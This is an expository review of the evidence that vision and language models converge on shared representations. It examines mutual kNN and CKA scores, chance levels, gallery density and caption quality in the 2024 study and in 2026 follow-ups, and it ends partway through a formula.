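# Confounds in the evidence that vision and language models converge

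## The 2024 experiment and the inference drawn from it

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as artificial neural networks improve, they come to encode the world in the same way, whether they learn from images, text or other data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues named the idea and presented its best-known evidence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its internal similarity structure resembles that of vision models. The language models had learned from text alone, so their resemblance to models that learn from pixels needs explaining. They proposed that both kinds of model are approaching a single representation of the same reality.

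In 2026 several groups re-examined this evidence and disagreed about it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of the reported trend to model size itself. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) finds agreement on broad categories but little beyond that. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) recovers the trend in newer language models when the captions are clean and informative. Much of the dispute depends on details of the original measurement.

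### Representations, kernels and alignment

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, which is the input's representation at that layer. This vector has 768 numbers in DINOv2-base, a widely used vision model, and 3,200 in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. Position 12 in one list doesn't correspond to position 12 in the other, so comparing the two vectors directly makes no sense.

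Researchers get around this by comparing relations between inputs. They take a set of inputs, compute how similar each pair of vectors is within one model, and enter the results in a table. That table is the model's kernel. For a representation $f$ and inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$K(i,j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

the inner product of the two vectors: multiply them number by number and add up the results. If both vectors have length one, this equals the cosine of the angle between them. A kernel over $n$ inputs has $n$ rows and $n$ columns however long the vectors are, which makes kernels from very different models comparable. Alignment is the degree to which two kernels agree on the same inputs, according to some stated measure. On their project page Huh and colleagues illustrate it with fruit. A text model and an image model are aligned if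 the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the first is about the same as the similarity between pictures of an apple and an orange in the second.

A vision model cannot take in a sentence, though, and a text-only model cannot take in a picture. Image-caption pairs supply the missing link. Given $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with captions $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the vision model yields one kernel over the images and the language model another over the captions:

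$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{img}}(x_i), f_{\text{img}}(x_j) \rangle, \qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{text}}(y_i), f_{\text{text}}(y_j) \rangle.$$

Row 7 of the first table corresponds to the seventh image, and row 7 of the second corresponds to its caption. This pairing is the only link between the two models, so the comparison treats each caption as matching its own image and no other. Koepke and colleagues point out that the 2024 setup implicitly assumes this one-to-one correspondence.

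### The hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that the representations inside neural networks are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks differ in their objectives, training data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text). They reason that a photograph and its caption are two projections of the same state of the world, and that a model which learns enough from either kind of projection will recover the structure that produced both. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Convergence is a stronger claim than alignment, because an alignment score describes two models as they are, whereas convergence means that models approach one common representation as they improve.

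Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one. Larger models are more likely to get close to the best representation. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which narrows the choice among representations that fit the data equally well.

They also work out an idealized case in which convergence follows mathematically. Suppose the world is a sequence of discrete events, and each event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such learner has a kernel of the form

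$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur within the same window of time and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, a measure of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Since every event has one image and one text, the images of two events co-occur exactly as often as the texts do. The logarithm therefore has the same value in both modalities, and the two kernels coincide up to a constant.

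Real captions leave out much of what an image contains, and the authors accept that the proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. The language models in their experiment also learn by predicting the next piece of text, not through the contrastive objective used in the proof. The proof therefore makes convergence plausible in principle, but the case that actual models are converging rests on measurement.

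### Two ways to score agreement

The main measure in the 2024 study is mutual kNN, short for mutual k-nearest neighbors. Take a gallery, meaning the set of $n$ items among which one looks for neighbors, and choose a number $k$. For item $i$, let $S_A(i)$ be the $k$ other items most similar to it according to model A, and $S_B(i)$ the $k$ most similar according to model B. Then

$$\text{mutual kNN} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_A(i) \cap S_B(i)|}{k},$$

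the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common. It is 1 when every item has the same $k$ neighbors in both models and 0 when no item has any in common.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take six image-caption pairs, set $k = 2$, and pretend that each model represents an item by a single number, so that the nearest items are those with the closest numbers. (Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers and use the inner product, but the counting is the same.)

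| Pair | Position in vision model | Two nearest images | Position in language model | Two nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | lion, car | 0 | lion, castle | 1 of 2 |
| Lion | 2 | cat, car | 1 | cat, castle | 1 of 2 |
| Car | 7 | tractor, lion | 15 | tractor, barn | 1 of 2 |
| Tractor | 8 | car, barn | 10 | barn, car | 2 of 2 |
| Barn | 13 | castle, tractor | 9 | tractor, castle | 2 of 2 |
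| Castle | 15 | barn, tractor | 4 | lion, cat | 0 of 2 |

The shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 0, and their mean is about 0.58. The barn scores 1 even though its closest neighbor is the castle in one model and the tractor in the other, because mutual kNN ignores the order of items within the neighbor set, as well as their distances. The mean of 0.58 is less impressive than it looks because the gallery is so small. Gröger and colleagues show that unrelated representations score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which here is 0.4.

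The other measure that matters throughout the debate is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It uses the whole of both kernels. Write $K$ and $L$ for the two tables, and center each one by subtracting row and column averages to get $\bar{K}$ and $\bar{L}$. (In matrix form $\bar{K} = HKH$, where $H$ is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all $1/n$.) Then

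$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\bar{K}\bar{L})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\bar{K}\bar{K})\,\operatorname{tr}(\bar{L}\bar{L})}}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two centered tables, and the denominator rescales this sum so that the score lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables, with each table treated as one long vector. Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or stretching them all by the same factor, does not change the score.

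On the six pairs above, CKA is about 0.17. With one number per item, the formula reduces to the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, and randomly re-pairing the images and captions would give 0.20 on average. The same toy data therefore score above chance on mutual kNN but slightly below chance on CKA. The car and the castle are the main reason CKA is low, because their positions relative to everything else differ greatly between the two models. CKA takes all of those differences into account, while mutual kNN depends only on which two items are closest to each one. Huh and colleagues made mutual kNN their main measure after early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend.

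### The 2024 protocol

The data were 1,024 image-caption pairs from WIT, a collection of images from Wikipedia with their captions. Later papers often call this sample WIT-1024.

The language models in the main comparison came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, each in several sizes. According to Koepke and colleagues, the BLOOM models were actually BLOOMZ, a variant trained further after the usual training on text prediction.

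The vision models were all vision transformers, a design that cuts an image into patches and processes the patches together. They came in five kinds, which differ in how they learn:

- classifiers that learned to label photographs from ImageNet-21K, a large labeled collection;
- masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image;
- DINOv2, which learns from images without labels;
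- CLIP, which learns from images together with their captions;
- CLIP models after additional training on ImageNet classification.

CLIP is a special case because its training uses language directly. Gröger and colleagues later followed the same protocol with these families, which gave them 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model.

For any one pairing the calculation runs as follows.

1. Run the 1,024 images through the vision model and keep the class token at every layer. The class token is an extra vector that the network carries along with the patches and that serves as a summary of the whole image.
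2. Run the captions through the language model and, at every layer, average the vectors of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the caption. The authors also tried using the last token alone, which showed no strong alignment. Wrapping the caption in a prompt and then taking the last token gave similar trends with slightly lower scores.
3. Truncate extreme values. Transformers tend to develop a few very large entries, and these could dominate an inner product, so the authors cut off entries above the 95th percentile. They also scale each vector to length one before looking for neighbors.
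4. Compute mutual kNN with $k = 10$ for every combination of a vision layer and a language layer.
5. Keep the highest score and report it as the alignment of the two models.

The last step searches across pairs of layers because nobody knows in advance at which layers two models will resemble each other. Brain-Score, a project that compares neural networks with brain recordings, had set a precedent for this kind of search. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 30 give 360 combinations, of which only one score is kept. The candidates also included concatenated features, which are vectors joined end to end.

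Huh and colleagues also scored each language model on how well it predicts about four million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They measured this in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode one byte of the text. Better prediction means fewer bits, so they plotted 1 minus bits-per-byte to make higher numbers mean a better model. A model at 0.6 bits per byte scores 0.4.

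### The result

Alignment rose roughly linearly with language performance and reached about 0.16. On average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbors were the same in both models. The authors left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. CLIP models aligned more closely than the rest, as expected from their training, and lost some of that advantage after the additional training on ImageNet classification.

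Koepke and colleagues refitted the line relating text prediction to alignment, using 19 language models from the 2024 study, four sizes of DINOv2, and Wikitext in place of OpenWebText. Text prediction accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in alignment. That is a strong relationship within this set of models, but they come from a small number of families, and models from the same family are hardly independent observations.

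Two further results accompanied the main one. The first compared language models' alignment with DINOv2 against their scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. This comparison added newer model families such as Gemma and Mistral. Alignment rose linearly with HellaSwag scores, while GSM8K scores rose more abruptly and only at higher alignment. The second result involved no language. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more of the 19 tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations to one another, whereas weak models varied more. This makes it more likely that competent models of the same kind come to resemble each other, but only the experiment with image-caption pairs tests whether the resemblance extends from images to text.

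### From the score to the conclusion

The plot shows a score that rises with model performance, while the hypothesis is about where learning in general leads. The 2024 paper's argument from the plot to the hypothesis needs four premises, though the paper does not list them in this form. A confound is any factor other than the claimed cause that could produce the same score or trend, and how it weakens the argument depends on which premise it affects.

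1. **The score measures shared structure.** When two models have neighbors in common, this is because both represent the items as related in the same way. A confound here means that neighbor overlap has some other source, for instance a gallery so sparse that both models pick the same item for want of a closer one.

2. **The data are a fair sample.** Agreement on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs stands for agreement on images and text at large. A confound here ties the result to some feature of the dataset, such as the rule of one caption per image, so that other data could give a different answer.

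3. **The trend is not produced by the procedure.** Better language models score higher because of what they have learned, and would not do so if their representations had no relation to the images. A confound here creates a slope out of the calculation itself, as when a deeper model offers more layer combinations and so a better chance of a high maximum.

4. **The trend reflects movement toward one representation.** Rising alignment is progress along a path whose end is a common kernel. A confound here leaves the rise intact but explains it by something short of that, for example by better models all sorting the world into the same broad categories while continuing to differ in finer detail.

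The first three premises concern whether the measurement is sound, and more careful measurement can in principle settle them. The fourth is harder because it concerns what the trend means, assuming it exists. Two models with identical kernels would have identical neighbors at every neighborhood size, so the hypothesis predicts that mutual kNN should rise. But a rise in mutual kNN does not establish the hypothesis because, as Gröger and colleagues put it, agreement on the full geometry implies agreement on neighborhoods, while agreement on neighborhoods is compatible with quite different geometries. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar point by arranging criteria of alignment in a partial order, with mutual kNN near the bottom. On such a weak criterion, a rise from a low score to 0.16 is consistent both with early progress toward a common representation and with vision and language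 models converging on a limited amount of shared structure and then stopping.

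## How to interpret a score of 0.16

A score of 0.16 means that an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbors are shared. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment. The same average could arise if most items had one or two shared neighbors, or if about one item in six had all ten and the rest had none.

### Chance level and multiples of chance

Even unrelated models share a few neighbors by luck. The chance level is the score one expects after shuffling the captions among the images at random. Suppose the vision model picks ten neighbors for an image out of the 1,023 other items. After shuffling, the language model's ten picks amount to a random draw from the same 1,023, and each has a probability of 10/1,023 of landing on one of the vision model's picks. The expected number of matches is therefore 10 × 10/1,023, or about 0.098. Dividing by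 $k = 10$ turns this into a score:

$$\frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{10}{1023} \approx 0.0098.$$

*From Plato to Aristotle* proves that this value is exact as long as no two distances from an item are tied. After shuffling, the number of shared neighbors for each item follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. About 928 of the 1,024 items would therefore share no neighbor, 92 would share one, and about 4 would share two or more.

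A score of 0.16 is about 16 times chance, which sounds like strong alignment, but it is also 16 percent of the maximum, which sounds weak. The two figures match only because chance is close to 0.01 for this $k$ and $n$.

A score of 0.16 is about 0.15 above chance, which is good evidence that the two models have something in common. If the items were independent, the score after shuffling would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.001. Real items are not independent, which widens the spread. Keeping the best of several hundred layer pairs also raises the chance level somewhat, a bias that Gröger and colleagues remove by calibration. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the difference.

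The multiple is much less useful for measuring how much the models have in common. Its maximum is $(n-1)/k$, which is about 102 here but about 100,000 for ten neighbors in a gallery of a million. In that gallery, a score of 0.01 would be a thousand times chance, even though the models would disagree about 99 percent of the neighbors.

The share of the maximum does measure closeness, and one can correct it for luck by subtracting the chance level from both the score and the maximum:

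$$\frac{0.16 - 0.0098}{1 - 0.0098} \approx 0.15.$$

The models achieve about 15 percent of the agreement available beyond chance. Whether that is poor depends on how much of the remaining 85 percent any pair of good models could achieve, which the formula doesn't measure.

### Two ways to arrive at the same score

Two models can score about 0.16 by agreeing only on broad categories, so the score alone does not show whether they agree on anything finer. Suppose both models sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 categories of 64 items each and agree on nothing else. Each model then picks an item's ten neighbors at random from the other 63 members of that item's category. The expected score is 10/63, or 0.159.

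Now suppose that every item has ten true neighbors, and that each model finds each neighbor with probability 0.4, independently of the other model. The remaining places are filled with wrong items that the two models almost never share. The expected score is 0.4 × 0.4, which is again 0.16.

The category-sorting models share a rough classification but no finer structure. The error-prone models have imperfect copies of a single representation, which is what "strong alignment plus noise" would mean. Mutual kNN at a single $k$ and $n$ does not distinguish these two cases.

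Koepke and colleagues favor an interpretation close to the category-sorting case. They argue that a score many times higher than chance shows partial agreement but not convergence, because identical representations would agree at every scale. In their experiments, as the gallery grows, agreement persists for broad neighborhoods but nearly disappears for small ones. They also consider broad agreement unsurprising, since vision and language models learn from overlapping internet data.

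The premise is sound, but failing this test can mean several things. *From Plato to Aristotle* offers an unproven conjecture about the limit of mutual kNN as the gallery grows and $k$ stays fixed. The score should tend to 1 if the two representations differ only by a local rescaling of distances, and to 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. For other smoothly related representations, it should settle in between. Two smoothly related models could therefore stay below 1 however large the gallery grows, for instance because one stretches certain directions more than the other does. The near-collapse that Koepke and colleagues report fits a limit of 0, the least favorable case for convergence.

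### The case for noise

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, develop the opposite interpretation into a statistical model. They assume that each input has a small set of attributes, such as "animal" or "outdoors", and that this set is the same for every neural network. The representation of an input $X$ is

$$f(X) = A\,\bigl(Z(X) \odot M(X)\bigr) + \eta.$$

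Here $Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the input has. $M(X)$ contains the weight a particular network gives each attribute, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $A$ assigns each attribute a direction in the network's vector space. The last term, $\eta$, is error from learning on limited data. Only $Z$ is common to all networks. Two networks could encode exactly the same attributes and still have different kernels, because their weights, directions and errors differ.

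Some of their results support this view. They compared 30 representations on samples of 1,000 image-caption pairs, again with $k = 10$. Subtracting each network's average vector and rescaling raised alignment for every pair of networks. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express each vector as a combination of a few active features. The sparse features usually overlapped more than the original vectors did, particularly across modalities. Neither step uses information about the other network, so at least part of the missing overlap comes from the way networks encode their inputs. But re-expressing a vector with a few features also discards detail, which could raise the overlap between models that agree mainly on broad categories.

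Their most direct evidence about noise comes from single English words. Language models and text embedding models (language models adapted to produce one vector per passage, usually for search) were more closely aligned on common words than on rare ones. The drop in alignment was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected from ordinary sampling error. The trend persisted among words that every model encodes as a single token, and within a single part of speech. This makes it plausible that scarce data makes representations noisier. But all the models in that experiment work on text, so it cannot show how much of the gap between vision and language is due to noise.

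### The case for a lower ceiling

Huh and colleagues also defended low scores on grounds that don't depend on noise, arguing that images and captions carry different information. No sentence conveys the full experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and no picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." They proposed that the information two inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how closely the representations can align. They left open whether this limit matters in practice, noting that CLIP learns only what images and captions have in common and still performs well on many purely visual tasks.

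This reply weakens the test of agreement at every scale. If fifty captions all read "a dog on a beach", a language model has no basis for ordering them, while a vision model can still order the photographs by breed or lighting. The models would then disagree about the nearest neighbors because the captions lack detail. That would be evidence against full convergence on these inputs, which anyone giving this reply has already stopped claiming, but the models might still agree about everything that both inputs contain.

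Nobody knows where the cap lies, because there is no known way to convert bits of shared information into an expected number of shared neighbors. A score of 0.16 would be impressive if the cap on WIT-1024 were 0.2, but poor if it were 0.8. The practical alternative is to compare the score with those of other pairs of models on the same kind of data.

### Random, jointly trained and same-modality models

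Herbst and colleagues made that comparison with $k = 10$ and 1,024 pairs, so the chance level is again 0.0098. Besides WIT-1024, they used COCO, which has photographs with short human-written captions, and DOCCI, which has long, detailed human-written descriptions. They compared four groups of models.

- **Randomly initialized models** have had no training. Similar inputs can still produce similar vectors in such a network, simply because of its architecture. This makes it a different kind of floor from shuffling, which destroys the pairing itself. Herbst and colleagues report these scores only in a chart.
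- **Separately trained vision and language models** are the case that the hypothesis is about. For this comparison they paired DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3 with one of two text embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and NV-Embed-v2.
- **Jointly trained models** learned from images together with text. They are CLIP, SigLIP 2 (a more recent model that also learns by matching images with captions) and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a much larger model for searching across images and text. Each supplies both the image vectors and the caption vectors.
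- **Same-modality pairs** consist of two vision models or two language models, and provide the same-modality ceiling.

| Models | WIT-1024 | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with Qwen3-8B, a generative language model | 0.143 | – | – |
| DINOv2 or DINOv3 with a text embedding model | – | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |
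| Same-modality pairs | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The same-modality row shows that 1 is an unrealistic standard. Given identical images, two capable vision models, DINOv2 and DINOv3, share only about half of their ten nearest neighbors. Differences in information between images and text can't explain this, because both models process only images. The realistic maximum for independently developed models may be even lower than 0.5, since DINOv2 and DINOv3 are successive versions of the same design.

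These pairs also limit how much noise can explain. In the example with ten true neighbors per item, a same-modality score of 0.5 would mean that each model finds a true neighbor with a probability of about 0.7, because 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5. If vision and language models were noisy copies of one representation, with independent errors of that size, they would also score about 0.5 with each other. On WIT-1024 the pair in the table scored 0.143, little more than a quarter of that. Vision models could also agree more with one another because they share errors that language models do not make. Errors common to all vision models would be systematic differences between the modalities, so averaging over more models or more data of the same kind would not remove them.

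Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a jointly trained model, reached 0.224 at its best layers on the same pairs that Huh and colleagues used, so the cap set by the images and captions is at least that high. The cap for separately trained models might be lower, since joint training can teach a model conventions that neither modality would teach alone. The score also depends strongly on the data. Every jointly trained model in the table scored far higher on COCO than on WIT-1024. SigLIP 2, for example, scored 0.285 on COCO and 0.079 on WIT-1024. Herbst and colleagues describe the WIT captions as short and noisy, so a score of 0.16 on them is better than the same score would be on COCO.

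The cap is therefore a strong explanation for the low 2024 figure but a weaker one for the remaining gap. Separately trained models passed 0.3 with better captions but stayed well below 0.5, and Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions stopped improving cross-modal agreement before it reached the same-modality ceiling. Herbst and colleagues conclude that vision and language models learn partially shared representations. They found the same order among the groups on DOCCI when they varied $k$ from 1 to 100, so the conclusion does not depend on the choice of ten neighbors.

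### Why models trained to match can score lower

On COCO and DOCCI, separately trained models scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose training consists of matching images with captions. This looks paradoxical. (It is also a different comparison from the one in 2024, when Huh and colleagues paired CLIP's image encoder with independent language models. Here both the image vectors and the text vectors come from CLIP.)

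Much of the paradox arises because CLIP's training and mutual kNN use different comparisons. The training rewards CLIP for placing a caption closer to its own image than to other images. Mutual kNN never compares a caption with an image; it only counts how many neighbors the caption's list and the image's list share.

Images and their captions can have different nearest neighbors even when every caption is matched to the right image. For example, images of a dog, a wolf and a cat could lie on a circle at 0, 20 and −30 degrees, with their captions at 0, 28 and −22 degrees. Each caption is closer to its own image than to any other, so a search for the right image always succeeds. But the dog image is nearest to the wolf image, while the dog caption is nearest to the cat caption. With $k = 1$, the dog therefore contributes nothing to the alignment score.

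Technical details of the comparison seem unlikely to explain the result. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens and SigLIP 2's at most 64, so Herbst and colleagues had to split long DOCCI captions into chunks and average the results. That could lower the scores on DOCCI, but the models' order stayed the same when the captions were shortened to about a tenth of their length, and COCO captions are already short. The choice of layer also matters little. They scored CLIP and SigLIP 2 at the final shared layer but searched for the best pair of layers for the separately trained models. When they ran the same search for the jointly trained models, SigLIP 2's COCO score rose by 0.016 and every other score changed by at most 0.006.

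Joint training does not prevent high alignment, since Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B had the highest cross-modal score on all three datasets. It differs from CLIP in size, design and training data, so we cannot tell from this comparison why it scores higher.

Two representations can be useful to each other even when their mutual kNN score is low, as in the 2024 result. CLIP can match images and text well, although its two sides share only about three neighbors in ten. Herbst and colleagues also point to earlier work that used small added layers and limited paired data to map separately trained models into a shared space, with better results than CLIP. A score above CLIP's does not prove near-complete alignment, because CLIP is a useful reference point but not an upper limit. On WIT-1024, CLIP scored higher than the pair of DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B.

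### Where the agreement lies

A single score also doesn't show which layers of the two models agree. Herbst and colleagues measured the score for every pair of layers on WIT-1024. Agreement between vision and language appeared mainly in later layers and peaked at 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. They attribute this to the more abstract, semantic representations in later layers. This explanation is reasonable because early vision layers tend to respond to edges and textures, which captions rarely mention.

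Vision models agreed with each other in three broad blocks of layers, all above 0.3, with a peak of 0.538 among later layers. The language models Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2 reached about 0.5 across many early and middle layers. So two models of the same kind agree through much of their processing, while vision and language models agree more weakly and only after most of it. The final layers never gave the highest score and sometimes fell far below it, so comparing only final layers would underestimate what the models share.

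Herbst and colleagues then looked for where the agreement lies within a layer. For each model and layer separately, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the vectors vary most, and discarded the rest. On WIT-1024, keeping enough directions to account for 40 percent of the variance preserved alignment for most models or improved it slightly. About 100 dimensions of the language representation captured most of the agreement, compared with 1,536 to 5,120 in the original. Much stronger compression made the score collapse, so the agreement involves more than a handful of directions. On DOCCI, which has detailed captions, they had to keep more of the variance, but 100 language dimensions were still largely enough.

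The contrast between 100 and 5,120 dimensions is smaller than it looks, because a sample of 1,024 vectors can vary along at most 1,023 directions, however many dimensions the vectors have. PCA also keeps the directions that contribute most to the distances between vectors, so it would preserve many neighbor relations whether or not another model shared them.

If discarding more than half of a representation's variance leaves its alignment with the other modality intact, that variance contributed little or nothing to the alignment. Herbst and colleagues suggest that it consists mainly of noise or of information specific to one modality. PCA cannot separate the two, because a direction that encodes the texture of a photograph has the same effect on a comparison with captions as one that encodes random error. Information specific to one modality would be a real difference between the representations,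 so only random error would fit the description "strong alignment plus noise".

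## Neighborhood size and the density of the evaluation set

Huh and colleagues counted ten neighbors per item, but ten is hard to interpret without the size of the gallery. The ten nearest items are the closest 1 percent of a gallery of 1,024 but the closest 0.001 percent of a gallery of a million, where covering 1 percent would take 10,000 neighbors. The relative neighborhood size, $k/n$ for $k$ neighbors in a gallery of $n$ items, therefore determines how fine a distinction the score depends on. Two models can score well by agreeing on rough categories when $k/n$ is large, but when it is tiny they must also agree on which of many similar items are the most similar.

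### Sparse and dense galleries

Every item has ten nearest neighbors, even when nothing in the gallery resembles it. Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog. In the 2024 sample of 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, the ten captions nearest to the photograph's caption include ones about a beach in Wales, a Swiss mountain and a section of Vienna's Ringstrasse. In a gallery of a million pairs, the ten nearest include captions about a beach on the same island, a map of its national park and lighthouses on several other islands.

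Two models can agree in a sparse gallery because they have few alternatives to choose from. If the query is a lighthouse and the gallery contains only one other lighthouse, both models may pick it, even if they would rank a hundred lighthouses in different orders. The agreement is real, because both models must represent lighthouses as alike to pick the right item out of 1,023, but it shows only that they agree on the category.

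A dense gallery contains closer neighbors for each model, and the two models may then select different ones. Another of the Wikipedia captions describes a 2004 Volvo S80 photographed from behind in Warwick. Among a million captions, the nearest describes the same kind of car in the same town, photographed from the front. The two captions are almost identical, but the photographs show opposite ends of a car, so a vision model could reasonably rank a different car seen from behind as nearer. Mutual kNN counts this as a disagreement, even though both choices make sense.

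### From a thousand items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues tested how much agreement remains in denser galleries, using DINOv2-base as the vision model and OpenLLaMA-3B as the language model. They always looked up neighbors for the same queries, the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. Besides these pairs, the gallery data included a million English pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. Only the gallery grew, so any change in the score comes from a change in the queries' neighbors.

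Duplicates would have distorted the test, because a second copy of a picture with the same caption is the nearest neighbor in both models even if they otherwise disagree. To find duplicate images, the team computed a 64-bit fingerprint of each image that barely changes when the file is resized or recompressed. They removed images whose fingerprints differed in at most two bits, along with captions that exactly repeated another. "Coat of arms" alone appeared 2,716 times in the Wikipedia data. This reduced the Wikipedia pool from 3.6 million pairs to 2.4 million and the web pool from 20 million to 17.3 million. The team drew the two large galleries at random from the remaining pairs.

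With $k = 10$, the score fell from 0.135 in the smallest gallery to 0.008 in the largest. With $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, which means that about 59 of the 1,024 queries had the same nearest neighbor in both models in the smallest gallery, and about one did in the largest. The remaining matches may still overstate the agreement, because in the examples the team displays, most matches in the large galleries are near-duplicates that the filter missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

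The score stayed about the same when $k$ grew in proportion to the gallery, at $k = n/100$ (10,000 neighbors in a million and 150,000 in 15 million). Koepke and colleagues take this as evidence of broad, category-level agreement.

The constancy itself is weak evidence of broad agreement, though, because almost any two models would show it. The nearest 1 percent of items occupy a region around a query, and a larger gallery adds items to that region without moving its edge. The score estimates how much the two models' regions overlap, so a larger gallery only makes the estimate more precise. Two unrelated models would also have a constant score, but it would be 0.01, so the evidence for broad agreement is that the observed score is about 0.13. Consistent with this explanation, the score was also stable on galleries of ImageNet photographs when Koepke and colleagues fixed a similarity threshold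 for each query instead of a number of neighbors.

Enlarging the gallery also helps distinguish between the two explanations for the score of 0.16. If two models agreed only on 16 equal categories, each category would hold about 940,000 of the 15 million items, and the expected score at $k = 10$ would be about 0.00001. If each model instead found each true neighbor with probability 0.4 at any gallery density, the score would stay at 0.16. The measured score of 0.008 is far from both. The models agree on much more than 16 categories, even if near-duplicates account for some of the score above 0.00001, but they are not copies of one representation with the same error rate at every scale.

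### Checks on the scaling experiment

A larger gallery makes the task harder for any two models, so the fall in the vision-language score would mean little if pairs of models from the same modality showed a similar fall. Koepke and colleagues compared OpenLLaMA-3B with OpenLLaMA-13B, and DINOv2-base with the much larger DINOv2-giant. At $k = 1$, the language pair scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size, and the vision pair between 0.35 and 0.45. Same-modality scores fell by at most a factor of two, while the vision-language score fell by a factor of 50 over the same range of gallery sizes.

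These pairs are an easy comparison, since models from one family share much of their training. The team also compared DINOv2-base with CLIP's image encoder, which was trained differently. That pair scored lower than the two same-family pairs, but its score also fell far less than the scores between vision and language models did.

Several other explanations for the decline also failed. The main experiment reused the pair of layers that scored best on 1,024 items, which might have been a poor choice for larger galleries. But the decline remained when the team repeated the search for the best pair at six gallery sizes, up to a million items, and when they corrected the scores for the upward bias that such a search creates. Replacing either model with a larger version or a different model (CLIP or Pixio for vision, Gemma-7B or Mistral-7B for language) also made little difference.

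The short, noisy Wikipedia captions could also have caused the drop in scores, so the team had a Gemini model write new descriptions, averaging 478 words, for almost every image in the million-item gallery. The new descriptions raised the scores at every gallery size, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

The pattern also appears with video and audio. As galleries grew to as many as 100,000 items, alignment between a language model and a video model fell when $k$ was fixed at a small value but held steady at $k = n/100$. The same happened with an audio model.

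### The trend at different neighborhood sizes

The hypothesis is about what happens as models improve, so the trend across language models matters more than any one score. Koepke and colleagues found that on the million-item gallery, the trend disappeared at $k = 10$ but returned at $k = n/100$, where it largely matched the trend on the original 1,024 items. They conclude that the 2024 result reflects growing agreement on coarse structure.

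The return of the trend at $k = n/100$ is good evidence for that reading. Its disappearance at $k = 10$ is harder to interpret, because all the scores there are close to zero. Suppose one language model scores 0.10 on the small gallery and a better one scores 0.14. If both scores fall by a factor of ten, the difference shrinks from 0.04 to 0.004. A plot of the raw scores then looks nearly flat, although the better model still shares 40 percent more neighbors with the vision model. Noise is also a larger problem, because at a score of 0.01 the 1,024 queries have only about 100 shared neighbors in total, so random variation of around 10 percent is likely. Comparing ratios of scores over more queries would show whether better language models have stopped gaining at this scale.

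The 2024 paper contains a test that seems to point the other way. In an appendix, Huh and colleagues kept the gallery at 1,024 items and varied the neighborhood size. They used a relative of CKA that counts only items that are neighbors in both models:

$$A(K,L) = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha(i,j)\,\bar{K}_{ij}\,\bar{L}_{ij}, \qquad \text{CKNNA}(K,L) = \frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}}.$$

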